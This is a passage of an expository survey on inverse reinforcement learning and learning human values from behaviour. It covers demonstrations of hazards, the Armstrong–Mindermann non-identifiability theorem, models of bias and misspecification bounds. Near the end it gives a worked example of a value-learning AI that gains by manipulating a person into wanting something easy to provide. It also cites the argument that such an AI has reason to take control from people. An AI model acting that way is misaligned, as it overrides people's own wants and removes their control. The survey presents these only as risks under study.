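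Qadri and colleagues tested their result with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. One car had much stronger control of its speed and steering. For each car, they trained a constraint network on about 200 demonstrations and separately calculated the true tube. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's region was larger. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. The researchers think the difference between tube and obstacle was easy to miss because earlier experiments often used agile agents.

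They suggest recording agents that move in different ways and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. Comparing the lorry with the car would shrink the forbidden stretch of road from 40 metres to 15, and adding a bicycle would shrink it further. They have not yet tested this method. It also assumes that the same things harm every agent, so it would fail to mark a pond as dangerous to robots if the recordings also showed ducks swimming in it.

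### Recordings of bad examples

Recordings of reckless behaviour and accidents show danger, but they can be misleading unless someone labels them as examples to avoid. If an agent in a recording heads straight for a pool of lava, inverse planning will treat the lava as its goal.

In *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019) label the demonstrators as bad. They trained simulated agents to walk into lava, or onto a road beside a pavement, and recorded the agents' states but not their actions. A second agent then pursued its own task and received a bonus for visiting different states from the bad demonstrators.

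On the grid where this helped most, the learner reached 85% success after 304,000 frames of practice, compared with 972,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On two grids where the learner had to cross between patches of lava, it needed only about 5% fewer frames. The method worked best when the lava was in a separate area, probably because a demonstrator also walks over safe ground on its way to the lava, and the bonus discourages the learner from crossing that ground too. The learner also had some direct experience of the danger, since entering lava ended its attempt with no reward.

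In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) labelled whole videos, typically four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour, with no record of the actions taken. They trained a network to tell which group a pair of successive frames came from, and used its score to scale the reward that simulated robots received for exploring. When the desirable videos showed running and the undesirable ones showed rolling or flipping, the robots learned to run and avoided rolling and flipping.

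In another test, the researchers labelled the left half of an area hazardous. The good videos showed movement to the right and the bad ones movement to the left, and the robot learned to explore mainly the right half. But nothing harmful happened on the left, so only the labels marked it as dangerous. A handwritten reward for staying on the right worked even better. The method had a greater advantage when good and bad behaviour were hard to describe in a formula, as with running and flipping.

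Failed attempts come closest to revealing a hazard that nobody has pointed out. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) gave each recorded attempt a single score, which was negative if the attempt ended in a collision. Their method treats every point in a failed attempt as possibly dangerous, then rules out the points that also occur in successful attempts. If the figure in the berry film took the same first two steps on every trip, but fell only on the trips that continued onto the dark tile, the method would rule out the first two steps and identify the tile as the danger.

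In a simulation with one round obstacle and recorded actions, this method picked out roughly the right region. It also marked another area as less safe because too few successful attempts had passed through it. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. Besides success or failure, the labels included a score for each successful attempt based on how close it came to the obstacle, so whoever set the scores had to know where the obstacle was.

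## Could an AI learn human values by watching people?

The methods described so far are meant to recover one goal or hazard at a time. Some researchers hope that an AI could use the same approach to learn what people value in general, and then act on those values.

Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem in 1998, is the best-known advocate of this idea. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that people should not try to write down fixed objectives for powerful machines, because any list will leave out something they care about. He proposes that a machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates much the same aim.

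Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the boldest version of this idea, in which an AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function here is like a reward function, except that it can depend on everything that has happened so far. The aim is to meet people's own standards better than they could themselves, whereas much of IRL aims at imitation, which at best matches the person.

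Shah assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and data, to find out whether it could learn human values by watching people even in principle. The AI can even see what a person would do if placed in any simulated situation with false memories of how they got there.

### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed what he called the easy goal inference problem: given a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, find a reasonable description of what that person wants. The problem is "easy" only in that it assumes unlimited data and computing power, and Christiano considered it wide open.

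*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. This person could be modelled as liking smoking, or as wanting to stop but repeatedly giving in. Both models could predict every cigarette, but a helper using the first would buy the person cigarettes, while a helper using the second would hide them. The table also shows that the person complains about smoking and buys nicotine patches, but somebody still has to decide whether the mistake is smoking or buying the patches.

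Even a perfect model of a person would reproduce their mistakes, so an AI that followed it would do only as well as the person. To do better, the AI must know which of the person's actions were mistakes. A crude account of mistakes may be enough for choosing a driving route, but Christiano doubted that it would be enough for designing a city.

### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits the person if

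$$p(R)=\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the person's policy. The watcher knows this policy and the workings of the world perfectly.

Every reward function then fits, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. With that planner, the figure in the berry film would walk around the dark tile whether it loved berries, hated them or didn't care.

Other pairs are just as strange:

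- The person plans perfectly and wants exactly what they did. The reward is 1 for each action they took and 0 for any other.
- The person plans perversely, always choosing the worst action, and wants the opposite of what they did. The reward is −1 for each action they took and 0 for any other.
- The intended explanation is reversed. The figure hates berries and loves the dark tile, but reliably picks the worst plan by its own standards.

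The reversed explanation always works. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$.

When an agent makes no mistakes, recordings from several environments narrow down its reward. They may not help when the agent can make mistakes, because a perverse planner can be perverse in every environment. The AI's loss could then be large. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to learning from behaviour. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, watching can't rule out the one that makes the loss this large.

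### Why simplicity doesn't help

The natural reply is that these explanations are absurdly contrived, and that a sensible watcher would prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By that measure the contrived explanations do very well, for the following reasons:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
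2. A program for the policy becomes a program for one of the contrived pairs with a few extra lines, such as "give 1 for doing this and 0 otherwise".
3. The contrived pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest explanation possible.

Suppose the shortest program for somebody's behaviour has a million lines, and the contrived explanation adds ten. The contrived explanation is then at most a few lines longer than any other explanation that fits. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the intended one. Simplicity still doesn't single out the intended explanation when running time is taken into account.

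The proof assumes a programming language in which these small additions are short. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is named "0" and is therefore the simplest, but they would already have to know that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is much more complicated than the contrived ones. Their main argument is that it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of someone's behaviour would need to include such details and identify which are errors. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument against relying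 on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if the intended explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

People infer what others want all the time, but the theorem shows that they must rely on assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the Boltzmann model's assumption that people choose better options more often. This rules out the reversed explanation, but it also makes the smoker's habit good evidence that they want to smoke.

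### Modelling particular mistakes

Evans and colleagues replaced random error with two specific kinds of mistake: false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They modelled temptation by multiplying a reward $d$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Suppose $k$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 20. From home, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six. The doughnut counts as $10/5=2$ and the meal as $20/7=2.9$, so the person sets out for the café. The route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut counts as 10 and the meal, now two steps away, as only $20/3=6.7$. The person goes in.

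A "naive" person doesn't foresee this, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid passing the shop. In this model, a long detour can therefore show that someone finds a place tempting, a third explanation besides danger and a pleasant flower.

The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, the agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a long detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

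Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a single trip and rated temptation highest, but they had already seen the agent choose the café twice. When other participants wrote their own explanations without that background, they more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference.

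These comparisons show that the program reasons somewhat like people do. They can't show that its conclusions are right, because the agent was a drawing and had no preferences to check them against. The program can also only consider mistakes that its designers have listed.

Researchers have since extended the list. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, since someone who is still learning a task will make different mistakes later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with impatience, short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat choices and occasional lapses, though in language models playing games rather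 than in people.

A wrong assumption about an agent's bias can make its reward harder to infer than the bias itself does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared simulated agents with different biases. When the program had a correct model of the bias, the bias made only a modest difference to how well the program inferred the reward. Wrongly assuming that the agent was Boltzmann-rational did far more harm. For example, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a better one further off. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implied that the distant reward could not be much better.

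### Learning the mistakes from data

A neural network might be able to learn people's biases even if nobody can list them all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids. The agents were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version with random errors.

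One method trained a neural network to reproduce the agent's planning, using 7,000 policies with the reward marked. It then kept the network fixed and, for another 1,000 policies, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the behaviour. A second method, which had no marked rewards, started with a network trained to plan almost optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

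The table shows how much of the maximum reward a new agent earned by pursuing the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted the naive agent's next action after the walls had moved.

| Method | Reward earned, all agents | Reward earned, naive agent | Actions predicted, naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| Assume it is Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 59% |
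| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 71% |

The last row is the clearest experimental example of the easy goal inference problem. When the program was given no assumption about how well the agent plans, it predicted behaviour better than any other method in the table, but the reward it inferred was nearly useless.

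The other rows show that a weak assumption can produce good results, at least in simple grids. But Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the neural planners were inexact. For agents without random errors, a program with an exact planner did better than the learned planners, even when it wrongly assumed that a biased agent was optimal. It reached 96% with the naive agent. Better neural planners could narrow this gap.

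The larger obstacle for real people is getting the 7,000 policies with known rewards. Researchers can pay people to play a game for points and reasonably assume that they want the points. But people's biases in a game may not resemble their biases in choosing a career, and the method assumes that they plan the same way in both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the planner. With either method, someone has to label what people want in some situations before the system can infer it in others.

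### How much small errors matter

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model will lead to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recordings and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model as little as you like, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing the behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, and a real person is unlikely to differ from the model at exactly those points.

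The encouraging result rules out such cases. It assumes, roughly, that raising the reward of chocolate never makes somebody switch from chocolate to vanilla. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2\leq\frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D(\pi,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's action probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's, $\pi$, and $c$ is larger when the reward has a stronger effect on behaviour. Halving the average error in the model halves the bound.

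Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed early. The estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers changed their model from assuming near-perfect play to matching how these people played. This is useful evidence from real people, but the researchers already knew that everyone was trying to land on the pad, and only its position had to be inferred.

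Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate, given unlimited data. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy if the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. The smoker doesn't meet this condition. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small mistake about how much the person discounts the future can do great damage. Suppose the figure in the berry film has a discount factor of 0.98 and the watcher assumes 0.99. Potential shaping lets the watcher add 990 for stepping onto the dark tile and subtract 1,000 for stepping off it one step later. The watcher values the later loss at $0.99\times1{,}000=990$, so nothing has changed.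 The figure values it at only 980, so crossing the tile is now better by 10. That is enough to cancel the penalty, and larger numbers would make the tile attractive.

A watcher who expects rewards to be small would rule out a reward of 990 when each step carries a penalty of 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a tiny reward for eating berries and an equally tiny penalty are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

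The two groups' results are compatible, since Hong and colleagues show that ordinary errors did little harm in simple tasks with one unknown number, and Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed in general. The lack of a guarantee is the more serious concern for an AI that pursues its inferred reward hard in unfamiliar situations. In the drawer experiments, training made a failure more common because the learned reward for it was too high.

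### Evidence beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent to infer what it wants. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it bets when those chances are good or bad.

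This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that. The variables in a brain aren't labelled, so researchers would need to establish which activity represents wanting and which represents believing, and that requires further assumptions. It would also help to watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards.

An AI can also learn more if it goes beyond watching and deliberately changes the user's situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for some fixed biases, no amount of watching can distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one in a different environment. If the bias depends on the user's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, a period in which no action earns a reward can reveal it. But such interventions do not work for every bias.

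A system that can influence people may also gain by changing what they want. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a person's present wants are the ones that count, and that leaving the person alone is worth 10. It could instead manipulate the person into wanting something very easy to provide. That would be worth 30 if the new wants count and 9.9 by the old ones. The average is

$$0.01\times30+0.99\times9.9=10.1,$$

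so manipulation wins. Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version of this argument. They add that if a person's decisions are poor by their own standards, an AI that maximises the person's reward has a further reason to take control away from them.

### Inferring one value from another

People also care about many things they never have occasion to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. An AI that learned only from his behaviour would have no direct evidence of this preference. The same problem arises with hazards that everyone in a recording avoids.

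His solution is that many values follow from others. Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. He defines the value of an outcome as its worth in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. If Miriam values flu at −50 and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth $0.2\times50=10$ to her. An AI that knows she values her health and that scorpions sting can predict how she would feel about a scorpion without seeing her meet one.

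This is a convincing answer to the problem of missing situations. It works even for disasters that have never happened, which are the hardest cases for methods based on past data. It could also make an inferred reward more useful, because with standard IRL we might infer that Miriam enjoys vaccinations and never learn that she dislikes flu.

But it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, the values that follow from it reverse too, and the links between them stay the same. An AI can use the structure to extend a correct set of values, but not to work out which set is correct. The AI also needs to know what Miriam believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

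### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Even a complete and accurate representation of human values would not make an AI act on them. A fraudster may understand very well what a victim wants. Kobayashi and colleagues' network represented the subgoals of the agents in its recordings. A network trained to predict people's choices could similarly represent their goals and still have no tendency to help anyone achieve them.

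Proposals for value learning usually assume that an AI will act on the values it learns. Shah assumes "by fiat" that the AI maximises the utility function it has learned, so that he can study the learning separately. De Font-Reaulx makes the same assumption.

Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced in 2016, builds the link into the definition of the problem. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward at every step,

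$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta),$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the robot's and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The robot doesn't, but it starts with a prior and learns from what the person does.

In a cooperative version of the berry film, a robot could lay a plank over the dark tile or fetch the berry itself. If crossing the tile lowers the figure's reward by 10, it lowers the robot's by 10 as well, so the robot has a reason to find out whether the tile is dangerous and act on what it learns. The figure also has a reason to teach the robot, perhaps by walking up to the tile and backing away, which would waste steps if it were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that behaving as one would alone is not always best in this kind of game, so a person who knows that the robot is learning may give it better evidence than an ordinary recording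 would.

The rules of this game give the robot the same reward as the person from the start, and it watches the person only to learn what that reward is. To build such a robot in practice, engineers would have to make it pursue $\theta$ without being able to measure $\theta$ directly. If they trained it on a reward inferred from behaviour, it would learn to pursue their estimate, including any mistakes in their model of the person.
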